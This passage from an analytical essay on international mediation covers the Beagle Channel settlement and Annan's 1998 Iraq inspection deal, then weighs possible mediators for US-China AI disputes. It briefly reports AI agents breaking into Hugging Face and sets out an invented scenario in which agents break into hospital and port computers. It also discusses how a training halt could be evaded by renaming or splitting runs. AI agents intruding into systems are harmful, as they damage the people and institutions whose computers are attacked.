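John Paul II's personal representative, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, worked on a settlement for the next four years. Agenzia Fides' *40 years after the Beagle conflict* notes that he died in February 1983, nearly two years before the two countries signed it.

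### The award and the treaty

In December 1980 the pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share rights in part of the surrounding sea. According to Mark Laudy's chronology of the mediation, Chile accepted in January 1981, and Argentina sent the Vatican a note of serious objections in March. Argentina's generals never accepted the proposal, but they did not break off the mediation.

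The final treaty, which the two governments signed on 29 November 1984, left the islands with Chile and changed the terms at sea.

| Issue | Award of 1977 | Treaty of 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| The three islands | Chile's | Chile's |
| The open sea | No boundary beyond the area around the channel, so Chile could use the islands to claim Atlantic waters | A boundary that turns back towards Cape Horn and leaves most of the waters to the east to Argentina |
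| Navigation | A line dividing the channel, so that each country could reach its own ports | Further rights for Argentine ships to pass through Chilean waters |
| Later disputes | No new procedure | Conciliation, then binding arbitration |

Argentina gained at sea, where Chile gave up claims that the award might have supported, but it recovered none of the land it had lost. Chile had refused to make such concessions under threat of invasion, but could make them in a settlement reached through the pope. Mediation also had a practical advantage over arbitration, because the mediators could trade maritime claims for land, while the judges had been asked where the existing boundary ran.

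### What the new government changed

For three years, Argentina's generals had a respected mediator and a proposal that gave Chile the same islands it eventually kept, but they did not accept the proposal. Relations with Chile worsened. In 1981 each country arrested the other's citizens, and Argentina closed the border. In January 1982 Argentina announced that it would end the two countries' treaty on the judicial settlement of disputes.

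Then Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain, and the military government collapsed. Raúl Alfonsín, an elected civilian, became president on 10 December 1983. Six weeks later, Argentina and Chile signed a declaration of peace and friendship, and later in 1984 the full treaty. MIT finds no significant reduction in tensions until Alfonsín took office, so the change of government best explains the timing. Alfonsín had not rejected the award himself, and he wanted to reduce the power of the armed forces, who benefited from a hostile Chile.

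The pope's mediation helped prevent a war until Buenos Aires had a government that would settle, and it gave that government nearly finished terms. The generals postponed an invasion for the pope but did not give up the islands. This fits Beardsley and Lo's finding that mediators help challengers make minor concessions.

Alfonsín also wanted political cover from his own voters, so he held a non-binding referendum four days before the signing, and about 80 per cent voted in favour. Even with the support of the pope and the public, the treaty passed the Argentine Senate by only 23 votes to 22. Muzas (2023), in *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence*, notes that the treaty settled both territory and navigation rights, and that the two countries are still at peace.

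### Annan's agreement in Baghdad

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq, and the Council kept economic sanctions in place. In late 1997 Iraq said eight presidential sites were off limits. Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, told reporters the sites contained more than 1,000 buildings, according to Inter Press Service.

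The United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq. Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* describes an attack as possibly only days away when Annan flew to Baghdad. He met Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, on 22 February 1998 and signed a memorandum with Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, the next day.

Vinuales treats Annan's mission as a later case of the Peking formula. But Annan had less freedom than Hammarskjöld, who could set aside the Assembly's resolution. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to admit the Council's own inspectors, so Annan had to persuade Saddam to accept the demand that Iraq was resisting.

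Annan's solution was to create a Special Group for the eight presidential sites, made up of inspectors from UNSCOM and the atomic energy agency and senior diplomats he chose himself. He appointed the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala to lead it. The inspectors would search the buildings while the diplomats watched how both sides behaved. Iraq could then say it was receiving the Secretary-General's representatives instead of giving in to UNSCOM, which it accused of spying for the United States. The accusation had some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq.

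Iraq promised little beyond its existing obligations. *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord* (Eisenstadt, 1998) points out that Iraq reconfirmed its acceptance of all relevant Security Council resolutions. In return, UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's concerns about its security, sovereignty and dignity. Aziz told reporters that diplomacy, not the American military build-up, had produced the agreement, but Annan said that diplomacy could achieve more with force behind it.

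American officials were sceptical at first but accepted the deal after Annan gave them assurances about possible ambiguities, according to MEES's *The Political Scene* (1998). Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the US Senate, complained that the deal gave Saddam a say in who inspected Iraq. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the memorandum on 2 March, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq* (1998), and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it broke its word.

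### What the inspectors could do

On paper, inspectors had immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access, including the right to return to the presidential sites. The Special Group visited all eight sites in late March and early April. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, reported that Iraq had cleared them out. The buildings were largely empty, and the sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers.

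This was partly a result of the arrangement, because Annan had to assemble a group of diplomats and agree on procedures before anyone could go in, which gave Iraq a month to prepare. The visits established that inspectors could enter a presidential site and gave UNSCOM a record of the buildings, but they could not show what had been there in February. Iraqi officials also argued that access to the sites should last only for a limited time, so the two sides still disagreed about what Iraq had promised.

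### From the memorandum to the bombing

Cooperation on the rest of the inspection programme broke down. In early August, Aziz demanded that Butler certify Iraq had no banned weapons left. Butler refused, and Iraq stopped allowing new inspections. On 31 October it also stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's monitoring of sites that inspectors had already visited.

The United States prepared another attack. On 14 November, with American bombers in the air, Iraq promised in a letter to Annan to resume cooperation, and President Clinton called off the attack. Saddam had again avoided bombing by making a promise to the Secretary-General. A month later Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002.

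Saddam also had little to gain by complying. Iraq wanted an end to sanctions, but in the published memorandum Annan promised only to bring the matter "to the full attention" of the Security Council. He could not lift sanctions himself, and American officials had suggested keeping them as long as Saddam remained in power. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991, so Saddam was probably not obstructing inspectors to protect a large stockpile. He worried about his personal safety, and about what Iran might do if it knew how weak he was.

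### Why inspection is harder to cover than a single concession

China had nothing more to do once the airmen had crossed into Hong Kong, and Argentina only had to leave the islands alone. But Iraq had to concede again each time an inspector asked for access, usually to the same UNSCOM staff it had originally refused. Annan's diplomats accompanied inspectors only at the presidential sites, so Iraq could not present its compliance elsewhere as a concession to him.

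In the earlier example, conceding with a mediator left the leader with a net gain of 1. Suppose the concession is an inspection agreement, and political damage from each later visit reduces that gain by 0.25. After four visits, the gain is gone. The leader may still sign to remove the immediate threat, then start refusing inspectors once the bombers have left.

An inspection agreement therefore needs a way to make later visits acceptable too. The mediator could send an observer on every inspection, but they would have to live nearby and travel at short notice, or the host government would have time to empty the buildings. The coercer could also release a benefit after each successful round of visits, as Algeria's bank released Iran's money when the hostages left. Annan had no money to release, and the Security Council had not agreed to ease sanctions in stages.

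## Which mediators could serve in AI disputes between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far discussed artificial intelligence without a mediator. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They held no further official talks on AI until September 2026.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

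Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials wanted a round devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington in September. Their priority was a working group of technical officials with the authority to negotiate. Instead, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, included AI in a round of trade talks in New York, which China's commerce ministry described as their first dialogue on the subject.

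After the Washington summit, the two governments issued separate statements. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the technology "artificial intelligence (AI)", a term Xinhua was still using in November.

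Each government could therefore describe the agreement in words that suited it, much as Russia and Georgia did with their map coordinates, but the United States and China needed no mediator to arrange this. The difference in wording could cause trouble in an agreement that demanded more of them. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A promise to pause work on "SI" could cover almost all AI work or almost none, depending on which meaning applied.

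It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance it. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents discussed AI there on 19 November, but their conversation was not a technical exchange. Five days later, a column by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session or a cancellation.

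The incident channel also lacks basic rules. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also give no third party a role in receiving alerts, checking them or proposing a response.

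### Concessions that would look like yielding

Trump and Xi can agree openly on limits that require little of either. After Shenzhen, Bessent said both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also told NBC that they favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither president has to give anything up until someone defines those safeguards.

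Admitting an incident would be harder. Bessent has said that either government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, so a government that sent one would be admitting that its own model was involved. He has also said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had broken into foreign computers, it would confirm his charge.

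Washington has an easier way out of a dispute because it can blame a company. now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible, not a group of agents. Blaming the company would help less if the victims were Chinese and Beijing asked why the American government had not stopped it.

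Halting a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, would contradict what Trump has told other leaders. He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle SI", and added, "we won't allow that to happen", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If he halted American training runs at China's request, his critics could quote these statements against him.

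Xi has left himself more room to agree to a halt. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he says AI must always remain under human control. His ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged both countries in May to "check brakes before setting off". But Xi also told the Shenzhen summit that the digital economy and AI were engines of growth. Agreeing to a halt at Washington's request would mean slowing a source of growth to satisfy a government that already restricts China's supply of chips.

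Trump may have almost explicitly ruled out international inspectors. In a report that Prokerala carried, the Indian news agency IANS quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* has him opposing "globalist regulation". "Robust" and "globalist" sound somewhat alike in English, and one of the agencies probably misheard him. If he said "globalist", a mediator who proposed foreign inspectors would be asking him to accept what he had just condemned.

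Chinese officials keep saying that relations with the United States must rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Inspecting only Chinese sites would plainly violate that principle. Cai Cuihong, an academic at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into systems of risk assessment or technology review that the United States alone had defined. She doesn't speak for the government, but even she, who favours exchanging incident reports and testing methods, rejects those terms.

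Concessions on chips would be the most visible. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the best that China could buy with a licence. Any easing would be seen as a retreat from that position. China would find it humiliating to endorse the controls. Beijing often complains of rising protectionism and unilateralism, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own alternatives.

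China is the target of American pressure over chips, but it applied pressure of its own in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earth metals in response to American tariffs. A mediator could ask for concessions on both at once. That might help each president describe the result as an exchange, but it would also tie AI to the trade dispute that delayed the talks.

### What the mediator would need

As in earlier crises, a mediator for any of these concessions would need both governments' consent and some standing with both publics. AI adds two requirements that Thant and Ahtisaari did not have to meet. The mediator should not depend on either country's chips or models, because a supplier could threaten to cut it off during a dispute, and it needs people who can judge technical claims for themselves. Someone must also be willing to take the blame for requesting a concession that turns out badly.

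Neither government has said whom it would accept, so the ratings in this table are judgements.

| Candidate | Acceptable to both? | Independent of their chips and models? | Technically competent? | Standing with the two publics | Willing to take blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Probably | Models yes, chips no | Yes | Respectable in both, important in neither | Reluctantly |
| Singapore | Probably | No | Yes | Better known in China | Reluctantly |
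| United Nations | China yes, Trump doubtful | Yes | Some, through its scientific panel | Good in China, divided in the United States | Yes |
| Vatican | China doubtful | Yes | Little | Good with many Americans, slight in China | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Perhaps | No | Some | Slight in both | Unlikely |
| Oman | Perhaps, as a host | Mostly, for lack of an industry | Little | Slight in both | Perhaps |
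| Switzerland with Pakistan | Uncertain | Models mostly, chips no | Yes, from the Swiss | Pakistan has friends in China | Pakistan perhaps |

### Switzerland and Singapore

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, part of a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Swiss officials have to consult Washington and Beijing about the agenda, so they can use those talks to explore what each side would accept before anyone asks for a mediator.

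The summit itself would be a poor place to make a concession, because dozens of governments attend and negotiate a declaration in public view. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States refused. Useful talks in Geneva would more likely take place in a side room, where American and Chinese officials could meet without either side having travelled for that purpose.

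Swiss universities can supply the expertise. In September 2025 the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne released Apertus, a language model whose code and training data are open to inspection. They trained it on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that runs on Nvidia chips. Switzerland can therefore evaluate a model without help from an American or Chinese company, but it could not easily replace its hardware if Washington stopped the supply.

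Washington has other ways to hurt a Swiss mediator. In August 2025 Trump imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and Switzerland spent months negotiating it down to 15 per cent. A Swiss president would remember that before telling American voters that their government had broken a promise. Beijing might therefore wonder how hard the Swiss would press the United States.

Singapore has better contacts with the people who build AI. It has its own AI safety institute, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for safety research, published as the Singapore Consensus. It also hosted Xi's meeting with Ma Ying-jeou, then Taiwan's president, in 2015 and Trump's meeting with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018. Singapore's leaders are familiar to Chinese audiences, and the US Navy uses the country's port.

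Singapore would be a better choice for an incident involving a runaway model than for one involving chips, because it has become part of the dispute over chips. Caixin reported on 24 November that the United States had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, on its export-control blacklist, along with other Southeast Asian firms, including one linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Singapore could hardly propose easing the controls without seeming to speak for its own companies. Beijing has also put pressure on Singapore. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs officers seized nine of the Singapore army's armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan, and kept them for two months.

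### The United Nations and the Vatican

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He had been asked whether talks with the United States were enough, and he supported those too. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, UN mediation made Chinese respondents more forgiving of a leader who backed down, so Xi could expect some benefit at home from conceding to a UN Secretary-General.

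Trump could expect less benefit from conceding to the UN, because many of his supporters distrust it. If he did say "globalist" in Shenzhen, he has made a UN request harder to accept. António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. The United States and China can each veto a candidate to succeed him, so the new Secretary-General will at least start with their consent. A personal request from the new Secretary-General, like Hammarskjöld's in 1954, might work better than citing any UN resolution on AI.

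The UN also has an independent scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly created it in 2025 to write regular assessments of the evidence. The panel could support a Secretary-General who called a pause technically sensible, but it was not designed to investigate a live incident, and its members have no right to enter a laboratory. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, so it would probably dispute the panel's findings.

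Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has suggested extending the American–Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to UN bodies. A promise to four other nuclear powers looks less like a concession to one of them. Negotiating this would take far too long in an emergency, but the approach could suit a standing rule that neither president wants to accept at the other's request.

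Wiaterek has proposed the Vatican as a mediator, and the argument for it starts with its independence. The pope buys few chips, sells no models and has no exports to tax, so he can take blame that a trading state would fear. Leo XIV is American, and after his election in 2025 he said he chose his name partly because of the challenges AI poses to human dignity and work. A president who paused a training run at his request could cite that request to justify the pause to the roughly one in five Americans who are Catholic.

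The comparison with the Beagle Channel is much weaker on the Chinese side. The generals of Argentina and Chile both ruled Catholic countries, whereas perhaps one in a hundred Chinese people is Catholic, the Communist Party is officially atheist, and the Vatican has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. Beijing and the Vatican have had an agreement on appointing bishops since 2018, so they know how to negotiate discreetly. Still, Xi would gain little at home by yielding to a pope, and Chinese nationalists might see an American pope as a stand-in for the United States. The Vatican could issue the appeal that starts a halt, but it lacks engineers, so others would have to check the data centres.

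### The Gulf states and Oman

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and ambitious AI companies, and they trade heavily with both powers. They also depend on American permission to import advanced chips. To secure an investment from Microsoft in 2024, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. China could reasonably suspect that a government in that position would pass on whatever Washington wanted. America's November restrictions on renting computing power abroad could make the dependence worse, because Gulf data centres need foreign customers.

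Qatar and Oman have stronger records as mediators and smaller AI industries to protect. Oman usually hosts secret talks between governments that aren't ready to admit they are talking. That could be useful if relations between Washington and Beijing collapsed, but the two presidents have met three times in a year and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so they hardly need a secret venue now. Oman also has few specialists who could tell whether a training run had stopped, and since July it has been a party to the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz.

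### A neutral and a friend

The pairing that worked in Belgrade would be hard to repeat with the United States and China. Milošević gave way partly because his patron stopped protecting him, and neither country relies on one. The nearest substitute is a friend whose warnings each government would believe.

For China, Pakistan is a possible mediator. It buys most of its weapons from China, and Trump has worked closely with it on Iran in 2026. It also carried messages between President Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai in 1971, and Kissinger began his secret flight to Beijing from Islamabad. If Pakistani leaders told Xi that the Americans would not improve their offer, he would know they had not said it out of hostility to China. Switzerland could write the text and receive both countries' promises.

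For the United States, Britain would be the most useful friend. Its AI Security Institute already tests American companies' models, so it could tell Washington privately that an incident was as serious as Beijing claimed. A team of three has drawbacks. Pakistan has limited influence because it depends on China more than China depends on it, and each extra government is another possible leak. The mediators would also have to keep their messages consistent, which Qatar and the Emirates have found hard to do with Iran.

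### The case for talking directly

Some specialists would put the effort into direct talks instead. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two countries should make talking routine before an emergency. The strongest reason for direct talks is speed. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, warns that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack by the other. An official who can phone a counterpart and explain that the act was not deliberate may prevent retaliation within minutes. Thant, by contrast, took most of a day after Stevenson's telephone call to issue his second appeal.

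Direct talks are also more informative than mediated ones. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials said the talks could show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Washington would learn less from a Swiss mediator's summary. Both governments would also hesitate to give a third party the details of a dangerous model, since every additional reader makes theft more likely.

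The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, argued in an essay in May that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective system of AI governance. That argument is about who can make the rules, and does not rule out a third party helping the two countries settle a dispute. Cai Cuihong disagrees even with the claim about rule-making, and thinks AI governance cannot be a closed club of a few technological powers.

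The presidents' friendliness is another reason to doubt that they need a mediator. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". When both leaders want to be seen agreeing and make the same promise at the same time, neither is obviously yielding. The agreement on military decisions fits that pattern.

But direct talks have so far produced easy agreements and long delays. Two and a half years after the meeting in Geneva, the two governments have a principle about nuclear weapons, another about military operations, and an incident channel without a published threshold. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that they were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit, but the summit produced no published rules for the channel. George Chen, a consultant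 who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with it could build trust. He may be right, but this approach leaves the harder concessions for later.

Friendly relations can also end quickly, and an unfriendly president will need more political cover to make a concession. By then it may be too late to choose a mediator, because each side will suspect any name the other suggests. The direct channel is better for the first hour of a crisis. A mediator becomes useful on the second or third day, if each government has a demand that the other could accept from a third party but not from its opponent.

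### A hypothetical two-week halt

The following case is invented. It assumes that Switzerland is the mediator and that Singapore provides technical staff.

1. In spring 2027, AI agents start breaking into hospital and port computers in a dozen countries, including the United States and China. They run on a modified version of an open Chinese model. The servers are in Malaysia, contain American chips, and belong to a company that rented them to an unknown customer. Each government can blame the other.

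2. Both governments use the incident channel. Washington asks Beijing to stop Chinese companies from training the next version of the model. Beijing replies that American laboratories are training more capable agents and should stop first. Neither publishes its demand, and neither can now accept the other's without appearing to admit fault.

3. With both governments' private consent, the Swiss foreign minister writes one page, about the length that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in September for a whole agreement on AI. The minister asks both presidents, in identical words, to suspend for 14 days every training run that uses more than 20,000 advanced chips, and to preserve all records. The text blames nobody. It avoids both "SI" and "AI" by defining the halt in terms of chips.

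4. Each president sends his answer to Bern. The Swiss hold the first letter until the second arrives and then publish both, so that nobody can report who gave way first. Trump writes that he is helping Switzerland to protect hospitals. Xi writes that the request is consistent with keeping AI under human control. Neither promises the other anything.

5. The companies save their unfinished models and stop. Because they can restart from the saved copies, the halt costs them time but destroys nothing. Singapore's specialists receive a daily report from each site and study the captured agents.

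6. The halt expires at noon on the fourteenth day. Either country can resume training without breaking its word, and nobody has to announce a decision to resume.

This arrangement would give both presidents the kind of cover that Thant gave Khrushchev. The concession is temporary and easy to reverse. It requires each government to refrain from a further step, and mediators have had more success getting states to do that than to give up something they already hold. Trump would still have to explain why he had stopped laboratories he had promised to leave alone. He could repeat Bessent's remark that the laboratories are free to slow down at any time, and describe the pause as their decision.

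The halt would give the two governments two weeks in which neither feared that the other was using the emergency to pull ahead. It would not stop the attacks, because the agents' model is open and copies would keep running wherever somebody had stored them. Engineers would have to shut those down separately.

### Where the halt could fail

Verification is the weakest part. In 1962 American pilots could see whether Soviet ships had stopped, but nobody outside a data centre can see what its chips are computing. A satellite can find the building and measure its heat, but chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. A company could also end its declared training run and continue it under another name, or divide it among several sites that each stay below 20,000 chips.

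The Singaporeans could begin with the companies' own records, which are easy to collect and to falsify. They could add meters on power lines and network cables, perhaps read by a neutral company like the one planned in the Swiss scheme for Russia and Georgia, which never started. Inspectors inside the data centres would learn the most, but both governments have reason to refuse them, and each visit would be a new concession, as it was for Iraq in 1998. No method would rule out the existence of a data centre unknown to the inspectors.

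If a government would gain 2 from two weeks of secret training and lose 10 if exposed, it can expect to benefit from cheating whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. Company records alone might well not raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, and both governments would know it. Even an honest government might then cheat because it expected the other to.

More sensitive monitoring has the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose each country has 20 sites large enough to matter, both comply fully, and the monitors have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any one site during the fortnight. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 40 sites is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Reducing the error rate to 1 per cent still leaves a chance of about one in three. If one country cheats at one site, and the monitors have an 80 per cent chance of catching it, they should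 expect 0.8 correct alarms and 1.95 false ones at the 5 per cent error rate. About seven alarms in ten would then be false.

The Swiss would have to decide whether to publish those alarms. If they published one, they would be accusing a superpower on poor evidence. If they kept it quiet and a newspaper found out, they would look like accomplices. A rule could reduce the danger by giving the accused government 24 hours to explain in private, but a guilty company could use those hours to remove the evidence.

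The halt might also hurt one country more than the other. If an American laboratory were three days from finishing a model and its Chinese rivals were still preparing theirs, the United States would lose far more from the same fortnight. Chinese engineers could use the time for research that needs few chips. Beijing, for its part, would worry that Washington would tighten chip controls during the halt. The Swiss could ask both governments to freeze such measures as well, but then the letter would cover the subject on which Trump has been firmest.

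The companies are another weak point because Trump would need several rival laboratories to stop together, and each would fear that another was continuing. Xi has more direct control over Chinese firms, but not over foreigners who have downloaded their models.

Public comments could undo the arrangement faster than cheating. An American official might tell reporters that China had stopped because its model was to blame, much as officials in Washington told them of Iran's supposed apology in July. Chinese state media might celebrate that Trump had obeyed a foreign request. Either president could then decide that the halt had become more embarrassing than the emergency. The Swiss could publish the letters on the condition that neither side comment on the other's motives, but they would have no way to enforce it.

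If the investigation were unfinished on the thirteenth day, Switzerland would have to ask for more time. This second request would be harder to accept than the first, because by then the companies would have counted their losses, opposition politicians would have read the Swiss text closely, and at least one false alarm would probably have leaked.
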